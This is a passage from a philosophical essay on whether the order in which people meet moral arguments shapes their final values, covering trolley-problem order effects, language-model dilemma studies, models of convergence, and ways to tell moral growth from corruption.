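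Schwitzgebel (2015) replied that experts were unlikely to learn anything about such familiar cases from a brief survey. He added that the important question is how large and common order effects are, and that he and Cushman had found shifts of about 10 to 20 percentage points in every type of case they tried. He also pointed out that the question about double effect came after all the cases, so a shift in those answers is a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. This last reply would be the strongest, but it depends on the result that did not replicate in 2015. A better test would ask people to rate both cases again at the end. If they had only been learning, the two groups' final ratings should agree.

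Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, raises a different doubt about the 2012 study. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should be able to remember her opinion and report it. If order changed her answer, she may never have had a settled opinion, and a careful philosopher would not build a theory on such a judgment. Schwitzgebel answers that, in the 2015 study, even people who claimed stable opinions showed the effect. Rini responds that few professionals like to call their opinions unstable, so the claim may not mean much. She would rather test philosophers on the intuitions they rely on in their own work and believe to be reliable.

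Rini also notes that order seems to have affected only 42 percent of philosophers in the 2012 study, even in the condition with the largest shift in support for double effect. That figure is the difference between 70 and 28 percent, so it is better read as a minimum, because anyone who moved in the unexpected direction would cancel out someone who moved in the expected one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups cannot accurately show the extent of such effects, and they instead tested the same people under different framings.

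People's intuitions about which features of a case matter morally may be more stable than their verdicts on cases. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect these intuitions. The order of cases might therefore influence how much weight people give to whether a death is a means or a side effect, even if they still agree that the distinction matters.

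### Language models

Language models could one day do some of this reflecting, and a few researchers have begun to study how the models' moral choices change over a series of dilemmas. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 3,302 stories, each with five increasingly difficult choices. In their example, a person who badly needs money finds a wallet. A stranger then claims it without seeming to recognize it, and finally threatens the finder with a knife. At each step, the prompt included the earlier steps and the model's previous answers. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. All were from 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old.

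Wu and colleagues labeled each option with a value, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and scored how often a model chose each value, from −0.5 to +0.5. Most preferences kept their direction but changed in strength. Gemini's score for fairness, for example, rose from 0.026 at the first step to 0.182 at the last. A few preferences reversed, such as Claude's mild preference for sanctity, which became a mild aversion.

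The dilemmas always came in the same order and the later ones posed harder choices, so the results do not measure an order effect. A model might favor fairness more in the fifth dilemma because of that dilemma's content. Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of earlier dilemmas when they varied how much of the story a model saw. Models that saw all five dilemmas at once tended to apply one principle rigidly, while models that saw each dilemma alone tended to favor care and were less consistent across the story.

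Wu and colleagues also report that some models' preferences are not transitive, but their figures don't show a cycle. DeepSeek-V3 chose care over sanctity 59 percent of the time, sanctity over fairness 57 percent and care over fairness 52 percent, which puts care first and fairness last. If fairness had beaten care, the preferences would have formed a cycle, and the final choice would have depended on which pair the model compared first.

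A direct test would be easier to run on a model than on a person. An experimenter could start two copies of a model in the same state and give them the same cases in opposite orders. A person who has seen the cases in one order can't come to them fresh in the other.

### From minutes to years

These surveys ask philosophers to judge several dilemmas in quick succession with no question in mind, which they rarely do otherwise. Horne and Livengood doubt that one session would have a lasting effect on a professional's beliefs, and Schwitzgebel agrees. He worries instead that opinions are unstable, so that different circumstances could push the same person one way today and another way next month. Over years of study, these effects might average out as people returned to the same cases in many contexts. But they might also accumulate if someone adopted a principle on a day when it seemed compelling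 and then spent a career defending it.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka has suggested that something like this happened to his profession. In a famous variant of Switch, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the one man's body did not stop it. Many philosophers think it permissible to divert the trolley in this case too. Otsuka wondered whether they think so because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the case alongside the ordinary version of Switch. He gave students a footbridge case and then a looping variant of it, before they had seen Switch, and most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one man in both cases. He polled them by a show of hands in a lecture and had no comparison group.

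Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and what they conclude. This is only weak evidence against Otsuka's suggestion, because authors may present the cases in a different order from the one in which they first met them.

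## Whether longer reflection brings people to the same values

Path dependence would matter much less if East and West came to agree after enough further reflection, because the order in which they first heard the arguments would then affect only how long they took to agree. Whether they would agree depends on what kind of process reflection is, and the outcome differs greatly among three simple models.

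### Three kinds of process

Imagine each person's values as a position on a line, which shifts a little at every step of reflection.

In a *mean-reverting* process, something pulls everyone towards the same point. Suppose each step removes a tenth of a person's distance from that point. The gap between any two people then also shrinks by a tenth at each step, so after *n* steps it is 0.9ⁿ times its original size, or about 35 percent after 10 steps and 0.5 percent after 50. If every step also gives each person an independent random push of typical size *s*, they never agree exactly, but they stay only about 3*s* apart however long they continue. If moral reflection works like this, a bad start does no lasting harm to those who reflect for long enough. But the pull could come from something other than the truth, such as self-interest, and people would then converge on the wrong values.

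If people's values changed in a *random walk*, each step would be independent of the one before, with no pull toward any particular values. The typical distance between two people who started with the same values would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so reflecting 100 times longer would put them about 10 times further apart. Their values would never settle, and a society's final values would depend on when it stopped reflecting.

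The third process is *Pólya's urn*, named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. The valley's version would start with two teachers, one who thinks animals have full moral standing and one who thinks they have none. Each new pupil picks a teacher at random, adopts that teacher's view and becomes a teacher too. The first pupil raises one view's share from a half to two-thirds, but once there are a thousand teachers, another pupil changes the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

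The shares therefore settle, but they are equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The view that wins the first pupil has a three-in-four chance of a lasting majority, and two valleys that began identically would end up 33 percentage points apart on average. Debate in a society like this could settle down even though the result was due to who happened to speak first.

People in a single valley would find it hard to tell the urn model from mean reversion, because opinion becomes stable in both. Someone could tell them apart only by comparing the answers people reached in several valleys after reflecting separately.

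Good reasons can overcome early luck in the urn, but slowly. If each teacher of the better view is 10 percent more likely to win a pupil than each teacher of the worse one, the better view will eventually take over almost completely, but in a typical run about a fifth of the valley would still hold the worse view after a million pupils. If good arguments are "a weak force", as MacAskill told Patel, they might need a very long time to prevail even when the only obstacle is an unlucky start.

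### The case for convergence

People who expect reflection to bring agreement usually rely on three claims:

- Much moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts.
- People can correct their errors of reasoning once someone points them out.
- Moral argument has brought people to agree before.

Learning the facts can clearly settle some moral disagreements. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who are mostly pessimistic about convergence, give the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But better evidence can also reveal disagreements that ignorance had hidden. Suppose two people oppose legalizing euthanasia because they expect doctors to abuse it, and the second person also thinks that killing a patient is wrong in itself. If they learned that doctors would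 not abuse it, only the second person would still oppose it.

Freivogel's simulations give some idea of how much disagreement might remain after reflection. Paired agents had the same valid arguments but usually reached different equilibria. Reflection made agents' commitments slightly more alike on average, which a pure random walk would not do. It made 27 percent of the initially incompatible pairs compatible, but it also made 17 percent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. In the latter cases, any theory that covered both agents' commitments was unattractively complicated, so each agent chose a simpler theory, and the two simpler theories conflicted.

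The agents in Freivogel's model never talk to each other. He suggests that real people who reached very different equilibria should take the difference as a reason to doubt that they had finished reflecting, and should reconsider. Reconsidering might bring their values closer together, but his model can't show whether it would.

The claim that people can correct their errors is strongest for mistakes they would recognize by their own standards, such as contradicting themselves. It is less clear what counts as an error when one person trusts a simple principle and another trusts a strong intuition against it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie contrasted ethics with science in this respect. Biologists who disagree about a hypothesis can usually agree on an experiment that would settle it. Moral philosophers have thought experiments and analogies, but they disagree about how much these prove. Wei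 Dai, a cryptographer who writes about the philosophy of AI, thinks the problem may require a breakthrough in understanding how to reflect on values that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Without one, people could correct every mistake they recognize and still disagree about which of their remaining differences are mistakes.

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that people have often resolved entrenched moral disagreements partly through argument, and that this gives us reason to expect fully rational people to converge. He added that the best explanation of this tendency to agree is that there are moral truths, though not obvious ones, for people to converge on.

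Derek Parfit looked for convergence among rival moral theories rather than among populations. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism agree about which acts are wrong, and he compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under rule consequentialism, it is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results.

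Parfit argues that revised versions of three moral theories agree about which acts are wrong. This is encouraging, because it suggests that philosophers who seem far apart may have been working towards the same answer. But not all of the theories' defenders accept his revisions. The philosopher Baumann also questions whether such agreement would support moral realism. Philosophers of science have traditionally argued against scientific realism by pointing out that rival theories could fit exactly the same evidence but explain it in incompatible ways. The three moral theories could likewise agree that an act is wrong but disagree about what makes it wrong.

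### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Even if people do come to agree, good arguments may not be the cause. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, and asks what besides good arguments could explain it. He distinguishes agreement reached through argument from agreement reached in other ways.

A bad argument can win people over because the speaker is eloquent or good-looking, or because listeners are afraid to stand out. In a 1936 experiment by the psychologist M. A. Sherif, people in a dark room saw a spot of light that seemed to move. Their first descriptions of the movement differed widely, but became more alike when they had to describe it in front of the group. A bad argument can also win because the other side lacks the standing or resources to reply, as has often happened to colonized peoples.

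People can come to agree without any argument. Rulers can tax dissenters or reward converts, and the converts' grandchildren may sincerely believe what their grandparents only professed. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon church, which renounced polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Sometimes people agree because they want a common rule and don't much mind which one, as when a football team chooses a shirt color.

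Realists reply that causes like these should push moral opinion in different directions, but opinion about practices such as slavery has moved in much the same direction in many places. Hassan answers that a shared psychology could also produce a common direction. For example, norms that fit common human emotions may survive better than others, or the weak may everywhere have reason to favor equality because it protects them.

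Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such explanations undermines Smith's argument. That seems too quick, since an explanation can be the best available even if others are possible. But he is right that Smith needs evidence about why people changed their minds, which a list of cases where they came to agree does not provide. Hassan limits his conclusion to the general public and leaves open whether agreement among moral philosophers would be better evidence.

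His list of causes helps to interpret Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, in which agents who reflected alone usually reached different equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that when real communities agree, interaction between people has probably helped. But interaction gives people better arguments and stronger reasons to conform, so it would be hard to tell which of these had produced agreement after a long public discussion.

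### Agreeing closely enough, and caring

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that convergence good enough to matter is unlikely, even in reasonably good conditions. In their view, it must be *widespread*, so that it includes most people with power; *accurate*, so that these people are right about what makes the future good; and *motivating*, so that they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor, and would keep doing so after learning that something else was better, does not have this motive.

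One possible explanation for why people with different worldviews already agree about so much is that hardly anyone has reflected very far. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 meters will still be close together, but they may be far apart after 100 miles.

How far apart two walkers end up depends on how they move. If they set off at slightly different angles and never turn, the gap between them is about 16,000 times as wide after a hundred miles as after 10 meters. In a random walk, which the essay's diagram shows, it grows about 127-fold. If something pulls both of them towards the same place, they stay close. The comparison therefore shows that today's agreement is poor evidence about the distant future, but it gives no reason by itself to expect people's values to diverge.

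People may agree today because they want the same means to different ends. Health is useful on almost any view of a good life, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both build hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create minds that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any preferences. The second might regard this as a disaster. If each listed improvements to the world in order of priority, the lists might match for a long way before they diverged.

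This argument is convincing when applied to people who want to push a single value as far as it will go, but many people don't. Someone who wants a decent life for everyone, with some pleasure, some freedom and some wild places, might be content with a wide range of futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume, based on an earlier essay, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If they are wrong, approximate agreement between people might be enough.

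If they are right, what they call *free parameters* become a serious obstacle. These are questions that a moral view leaves open, and that people could answer in many ways without making a mistake they would recognize. Two people who both become classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, but they still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. People who value several things must also decide how to trade them off. The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simplicity, and how far a person is willing to move from their original values.

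Even a small chance of disagreement on each question can make full agreement unlikely. If two people have an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they have only an 11 percent chance of agreeing on all ten. With 30 questions, the chance is about one in 800. The questions may not be independent, however. If one discovery about consciousness settled a dozen of them at once, full agreement would be much more likely. The argument is therefore weakest if some deep fact would answer many moral questions together, which is roughly what many realists hope.

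Moorhouse and MacAskill treat moral realism and anti-realism separately. If realism is true, they think people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs but less likely to act on them, because the truth may seem strange and have little to do with what people want. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If so, people may avoid learning truths that would require them to give up too much. Others think a person can believe an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it, so people might all accept the truth and still not act on it.

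Moorhouse and MacAskill use the example of a birthday present to show that people may not be motivated to act on the values they would reach through reflection. A man might suspect that after countless years of reflection he would see no reason to favor his partner over a stranger, but he would probably still buy his partner a present. They also doubt that wealth will make people much more altruistic, since billionaires now give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

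Nobody knows what the moral truth is, so it is hard to judge how strange it would seem. Understanding why something matters can also change what a person wants. Someone who learns that fish feel pain, for example, may no longer enjoy eating them. But this change depends on understanding the reason, and people today might be unable to understand reasons that took a million years to find.

If anti-realism is true, people will more easily care about their idealized values, because those values grow out of what they already want, but nothing independent of their desires leads different people to the same values. An anti-realist might respond that human nature gives people many of the same basic desires, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these desires are far too vague to settle so many detailed questions.

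Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested something similar by organizing their agents' intuitions around one key feature, so that agents felt inclined to accept only cases that had it. This helped the agents agree when they had intuitions about only a few cases, but it made no discernible difference once they had intuitions about more than roughly a tenth of cases. Shared desires may still be enough for broad agreement.

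Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is less likely than many people expect that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If shared human desires are too vague to produce exact agreement, it would have to come from something else, perhaps very strong arguments or experiences whose value is obvious to anyone who has them. These could also persuade minds that are not human. They therefore think it more likely that either almost nobody converges or many different kinds of mind do. They place more hope in a minority finding the right view and then compromising with everyone else.

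### If reflection leads to several answers

One response is to accept that some questions have no single answer, as in the case of the many fully informed Maras. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Gloor quotes in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, goes further and doubts that idealized values can serve as a privileged and authoritative standard. He thinks people can choose how much authority to give the results of different procedures. Mara could treat her possible future selves as advisers, but she would still have to decide for herself.

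In Gloor's terms, someone in this situation has under-defined values. The term covers people who would remain undecided even with perfect information, and people who would become confident of different answers in different runs of reflection. Values can be more or less under-defined, and often this is harmless. Mara, for example, may never need a view on the exact value of music compared with poetry. Under-defined values become a problem if she has been waiting to find the answer through reflection, and would have approached things differently had she known she might never find it.

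Gloor thinks that in that case she will eventually have to commit to certain principles. He compares her to someone who wants to be athletic and discovers that marathon runners and sprinters need very different bodies. Neither is the correct kind of athlete, but someone who loves long-distance running can train for it wholeheartedly while knowing that others will reasonably choose to sprint. To use Parfit's image, there may be several mountains, and a person can climb one without believing that everyone else should climb it too.

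Some people argue that it is still safer to act as if careful reflection would lead everyone to the same values. If it would, a person who refuses to reflect misses something important. If it would not, no answer is better than any other, and a person who reflects loses nothing.

Gloor accepts this for people who have no strong convictions, but not for those who do. Suppose a woman has devoted her life to preventing animal suffering, understands the alternatives well, and finds none of them as compelling. If she reflects with a completely open mind and there is no common answer to find, she may end up caring about something else only because of the order in which she met the arguments. By her present values that is a loss, and Gloor argues that it is the same kind of loss as missing the moral truth, because in both cases she fails to act on what she would find most worth caring about. Whether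 the bet is worth making then depends on how likely she thinks each outcome is. She could also reflect cautiously, correcting factual mistakes and filling in details while protecting her central conviction.

But Aristotle could have said the same about slavery. Gloor tries to exclude such cases by requiring that people understand the alternatives well, which they might show by explaining an opposing view so convincingly that its supporters would take them for one of their own. But in the *Politics*, Aristotle discussed the view of people who thought slavery unjust. A commenter on Gloor's essay asked what, short of refusing to listen, would stop a later argument from changing a person's mind. Gloor replied that a conviction need not be that rigid. However, a less rigid conviction gives a person less protection against being argued out of it by chance.

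## Telling moral growth from corruption

Someone who wants her convictions to change through good arguments but not by chance needs a way to tell the two apart. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) explains why this is hard by comparing people with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written into a slot in its code. Its programmers could make it far smarter and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that its goal had not changed. People have no such slot. They have beliefs, desires, habits and intuitions with many conflicts among them, which idealization is supposed to turn into coherent values. We can't require idealization to leave a person's values unchanged, because part of its purpose is to settle what those values are.

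### Three doubtful cases and a clear one

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The book may be a kind of brainwashing, or it may offer a more compelling vision of life than her own. She knows in advance that she would believe the second if she read it, but this doesn't settle whether she should.

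Another of his cases is a machine that produces bliss. Its users' brains receive such strong reward signals that they come to regard time in the machine as the highest good, even if they used to value other things above pleasure. The signals are the same kind that people get from travel, good food or romantic love. The users may be addicts who are happy with their addiction, or they may have discovered how good an experience can be.

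Carlsmith's strangest case is "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. Carlsmith thinks a being with anything like full information would have to be about this alien. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrored machines, which compute something humans have no concept of. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and mentions abstract jazz. He tells the present Joe that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake.

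A standard that can handle these cases should also recognize ordinary moral growth. Suppose Anton grew up in a valley believing that the people over the mountain don't grieve for their children as his own people do. It never bothered him that his people took their land. Then he spends a winter working among them and watches a family bury a son. He realizes that he has seen such grief before and always explained it away, and by spring he thinks these people matter as much as his neighbors.

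### The person before and the person after

Anton, the new egoist, the machine's users and galaxy Joe all approve of what happened to them. There is good reason to take their approval seriously. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have known both, and only the older Anton knows what it is like both to be prejudiced and not to be.

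The machine's users have also known both, since they remember friendship and music, and they prefer the machine. Mill faced a similar problem with people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones, and replied that they have lost their capacity for the higher kind. The same may be true of the machine's users, but they will answer that they have lost an illusion. We could decide between these descriptions only if we already knew which pleasures are better.

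Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is "too cheap". If someone brainwashed a man into caring only about paperclips, the man would probably be delighted with the change, since it added one more person devoted to making them. Later approval is better evidence when the process could easily have led to regret. If half of those who spend a year in a monastery wish they hadn't, the gratitude of the other half is some evidence that the year was good for them. Regret is more informative than approval, because a person who comes out with new values and still wishes she had kept the old ones is judging by more than the standards the process gave her.

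We could instead ask the person beforehand. The altruist deciding whether to open the novel does not want to become an egoist. By her current values, a future in which she stops caring about other people is a loss, however pleased she will be with it. Giving the earlier self a veto would let her refuse the novel, and would protect people from the machine and from brainwashers.

But the younger Anton would have used a veto too. This objection came up in the discussion of *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong 2013), a thought experiment about someone who repeatedly improves his own values. One commenter pointed out that a committed racist would never accept a version of his values without the racism, even if only more evidence and less bias had removed it. Lukas Gloor imagined an 18th-century man there who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. The man may be right about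 where the reasoning leads, but he is wrong to treat that as a reason not to start. Gloor thought that people should have no say over a conclusion until they have gone through the arguments for it, since the values they already hold may have implications that they would find even more absurd.

A more modest proposal is to let the earlier self approve the procedure and leave the result open. The younger Anton might have agreed that people should live among strangers before judging them, without guessing how this would change his opinions. Carlsmith raises three problems with this. First, people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Second, it is unclear why their views about procedure should outrank their other values. Harriet, in his example, wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't want this. Most of us side with the wish, but both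 are desires, and the wish doesn't obviously have more authority because it is about the other desire. Third, people can choose bad procedures. Some would fix their beliefs early and never learn anything that might disturb them, and others would agree to stare at a hypnotic pattern.

Another commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested letting the two selves argue, and accepting the change if the later self could convince the earlier one. Someone else asked how anyone would tell convincing from hypnotizing. The later self might hypnotize the earlier one without thinking it was cheating, if its ethics had come to treat hypnosis as the most efficient way for a wise mind to communicate with a simpler one.

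### Seeking values one does not yet have

Two philosophers have explained how people can reasonably pursue things they do not already value. If this were never reasonable, the earlier self's veto would be hard to reject.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and that also change what they care about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. You cannot weigh a vampire's life against your present one, because you don't know what it is like and would afterwards judge it with a vampire's preferences. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't help much, since the change itself may have produced it. Paul thinks having a first child is like this in many ways.

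Paul suggests choosing by whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. You can then choose rationally without foreseeing how good the result will be. But curiosity could equally lead a person to have a child, read the egoist novel or enter the machine. Paul is trying to explain how someone can make such choices rationally, and a rational choice can still lead to corruption.

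Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) helps more in telling the cases apart, because it describes people who work towards a value over time. One example is a student in a music class who can tell that there is more in the music than she can hear. When she gets bored, she treats the boredom as her own failing and keeps listening. A student who only wants an easy grade will do as little as possible, and someone who already loves the music doesn't need the class. Callard calls the aspiring student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they provisionally stand in for the better reasons she will have once she can hear what is there. Callard holds that the later self sets the standard, since only the person who has learned to love music fully understands what the student was trying to do.

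This distinguishes the music student from the altruist who reads the novel. The altruist isn't trying to become an egoist, and she doesn't see her concern for other people as a limitation she hopes to overcome. Most people who try the bliss machine aren't trying to become its devotees either.

Aspiration isn't the same as growth. Anton improved even though he may have gone over the mountain only for the wages. A young man might join a cruel sect because he senses a depth in its devotion that he cannot yet share. He treats his pity for outsiders as a weakness, works for years to overcome it, and succeeds. He has done everything the music student did. Callard can explain why it was not irrational for him to want values he did not yet have, but we need another account to explain what went wrong.

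### One small step at a time

Perhaps the mistake is to compare selves that are so far apart. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". A change of values passes this test of *stepwise endorsement* if the reflector approves each small step just before taking it. Each self then has to trust only a slightly wiser version of itself, not a stranger it can't understand, and that wiser version will be better able to judge the next step. People do grow up like this, and the test allows Anton to change his mind over a winter.

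Christiano did not expect it to solve the whole problem. He thought it was useful for obvious early improvements, such as removing the risk of extinction or ending some kinds of destructive conflict. After a few steps, he thought, people would still face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. Even the early steps involve value judgments. Different first steps could strengthen different sides of a conflicted person, or give different members of a group more power over what happens next.

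The best-known objection comes from Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He accepts the same sum for a pill that would make him 1 percent less reluctant to murder, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and could give the money to charity. He is willing to take five of these pills but no more. After the fifth, however, he has only 95 percent of his original pacifism, and he now thinks that 90 percent would be fine.

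Approval at each step doesn't guarantee that the original person would approve of the result. Suppose each pill makes Gandhi one point less pacifist, and each Gandhi will accept a version of himself up to five points less pacifist. Gandhi at 100 approves of Gandhi at 95, who approves of Gandhi at 90, but Gandhi at 100 does not approve of Gandhi at 90. After 20 rounds and 100 pills he has no pacifism left, although each Gandhi along the way approved of the next one.

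Alexander's remedy is a fence, a limit that Gandhi commits to in advance. He could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Once he reaches 95 percent he will want to move the fence to 90, so it works only if it can bind him after he disagrees with it. This again gives the earlier self a veto, though only past a fixed point, and it has the same problem as before, since a racist could build a fence around 95 percent of his racism. The commenter who raised that problem proposed a compromise, in which a person's approved values could be at most two or three steps from their current ones, and they could vote to change the limit later. That would slow good changes as well as bad ones.

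Armstrong's thought experiment shows that a chain of apparent reasons can lead values astray, as can Gandhi's pills, which work on his brain and give him no reasons. A man who wants to be more altruistic extends his concern to all sentient creatures equally, and after several more upgrades he cares about everything and no longer distinguishes living things from rocks. Yudkowsky, whose proposal for extrapolating human wishes was Armstrong's target, imagined showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. One commenter thought the first step was already a mistake, because "more altruism" was too vague to preserve what the man cared about, while another objected only to the last step.

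Another commenter suggested keeping the original self around so that each new version has to explain itself to him. This differs from a plain veto because the original hears the arguments before he decides. Anton in the spring could tell his younger self about the burial and the other times they had both looked away, but a Gandhi at 60 percent could tell the original only that he now minds killing less.

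The original could still make mistakes in judging the explanations, so someone would have to check his work. Carlsmith tries to imagine an ideal version of this process, in which ten copies of him think for a thousand years and take no step unless ten more copies, after another thousand years of thought, would endorse it. But he sees no reason to stop there rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years, or add checkers for the checkers. In practice, people can settle for a process better than the alternatives. The regress is worse for someone who thinks the output of the ideal process *makes* things valuable, because there always seems to be a more ideal process.

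### How the change came about

Besides asking who should approve of a change, we can look at its causes. Carlsmith considers the idea that an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. This reasoning is sound when there is a truth to find. Suppose a fiery speaker named Bob can convince people of anything. If he is just as likely to convince a woman of a false claim as of a true one, the fact that he convinced her should not change how probable she thinks the claim is.

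Bob rightly fails this test, and so would a pattern of pixels that could implant any belief. The bliss machine probably fails too, if its engineers could use the same reward to make people prize counting bricks above everything. But the test also makes much of ordinary life look suspicious. As Carlsmith notes, people become attached to their hometowns and families, and would have become attached to different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. Anton might have grown fond of any people he lived with for a winter, so his fondness alone tells him little about these people in particular, though what he learned about their grief tells him more.

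The egoist novel passes the test because it works through its content, and nobody could get the same effect by replacing egoism with another message. Carlsmith worries that there may be far worse examples, ideas whose content takes over anyone who examines them. He adds that anti-realists can't use the usual explanation of why indiscriminate persuasion is bad, that it doesn't reliably lead to the truth.

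Theories of personal autonomy, which try to explain what makes a desire or value a person's own, give a fuller account of what can go wrong in the history of a change. Harry Frankfurt's influential theory, however, did not consider history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt held that people act autonomously when they want to be moved by the desires that do move them and wholeheartedly endorse those desires. On this view, a smoker who hates her craving does not act autonomously when she gives in to it. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) quotes Frankfurt as writing that once a person's desires are well integrated and unequivocally his, "it makes no difference" to his moral responsibility how he came to have them.

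This theory has some appeal, because nobody chooses the upbringing that first shapes their values. If an unchosen origin were enough to disqualify a value, people would have none left. But the theory has the same weakness as asking the later self, because a thorough brainwasher would change what his victims want to want as well as what they want. Critics object that the higher-level desires need a test of their own, which starts a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* records that Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. But the users of the bliss machine would also be satisfied in this sense.

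John Christman therefore added conditions about the past. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argued that a desire is a person's own if, roughly, she did not resist its development when she paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also be minimally rational and not be deceiving herself. Christman (2020) stresses in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* that her endorsement doesn't count if her circumstances effectively prevented her from reflecting. This could rule out the bliss machine, if its rewards are so strong that users cannot think about what is happening to them. The novel would be harder to rule out. The altruist dreads egoism now, but she can stop and think after every chapter, and if the book is as persuasive as it is reputed to be, she will not resist the change.

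Mele imagines an exceptionally kind woman who has worked hard to become that way. One night, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and in the morning she acts on them. Many people feel that she is not responsible for what she does, even if she now wholeheartedly endorses it. Mele generalizes from this case to the principle that a person is not responsible for an action if two conditions hold. First, her long-standing values, for which she was responsible, ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. Second, recent manipulation that she neither agreed to nor was to blame for suddenly and radically changed those values, leaving nothing from them to help her resist.

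The principle requires only that a person lack a history of this kind. Mele avoids requiring people to have the right sort of past because he can imagine a being, Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values. If such a being is possible, she might be responsible for what she does in her first moment.

Mele's principle concerns responsibility, so it doesn't settle whether a change counts as growth, but it identifies one clear way a change can fail to be the person's own. It doesn't rule out the novel's effect if the altruist knowingly chooses to read it, or the pills' effects, since Gandhi consents to every pill. It also doesn't distinguish good values from bad ones. Suppose the manipulators give a ruthless killer the values of a kind woman. By the same reasoning, he deserves no credit for the kind things he does the next morning. Yet even people who object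 to how his values changed can be glad that they did, and hardly anyone would want to restore the old ones.

Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts theories of autonomy that allow any values people accept on their own with theories that require an ability to adjust one's values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. Someone who holds the second kind of theory could say that the new egoist has lost some autonomy, but would first have to argue that egoism is unreasonable.

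### Correcting an error or an omission

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought that moral arguments are usually about whether a move from one position to another is an improvement. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he suggested that we can show it is by showing, for example, that the move resolves a contradiction or confusion in the old position, or takes account of something important that the old position left out. This requires only a comparison of the two positions, not proof that the new one is finally correct. Often the comparison works in just one direction, because someone who has made the move can explain what they used to get wrong but could return to the old view only by forgetting what they saw.

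Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, use this idea to argue for richer ways of representing values in AI systems and institutions. A system that records only that people prefer one thing to another can't distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change. The shift from accepting slavery to rejecting it would look like any other change in preferences, because the system has no record of the reasons for it. Edelman and colleagues suggest that one value may improve on another by addressing an error or omission in it. When two values conflict, a more comprehensive one might explain when each matters. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for example, might come to see both as parts of respect for the person they are talking to.

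They also describe an attempt to make such comparisons in practice. A language model interviewed people about difficult questions, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, which moved some of them away from slogans. People who began by wanting to quote the Bible at her turned out to care about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a particular situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph of which values people considered wiser.

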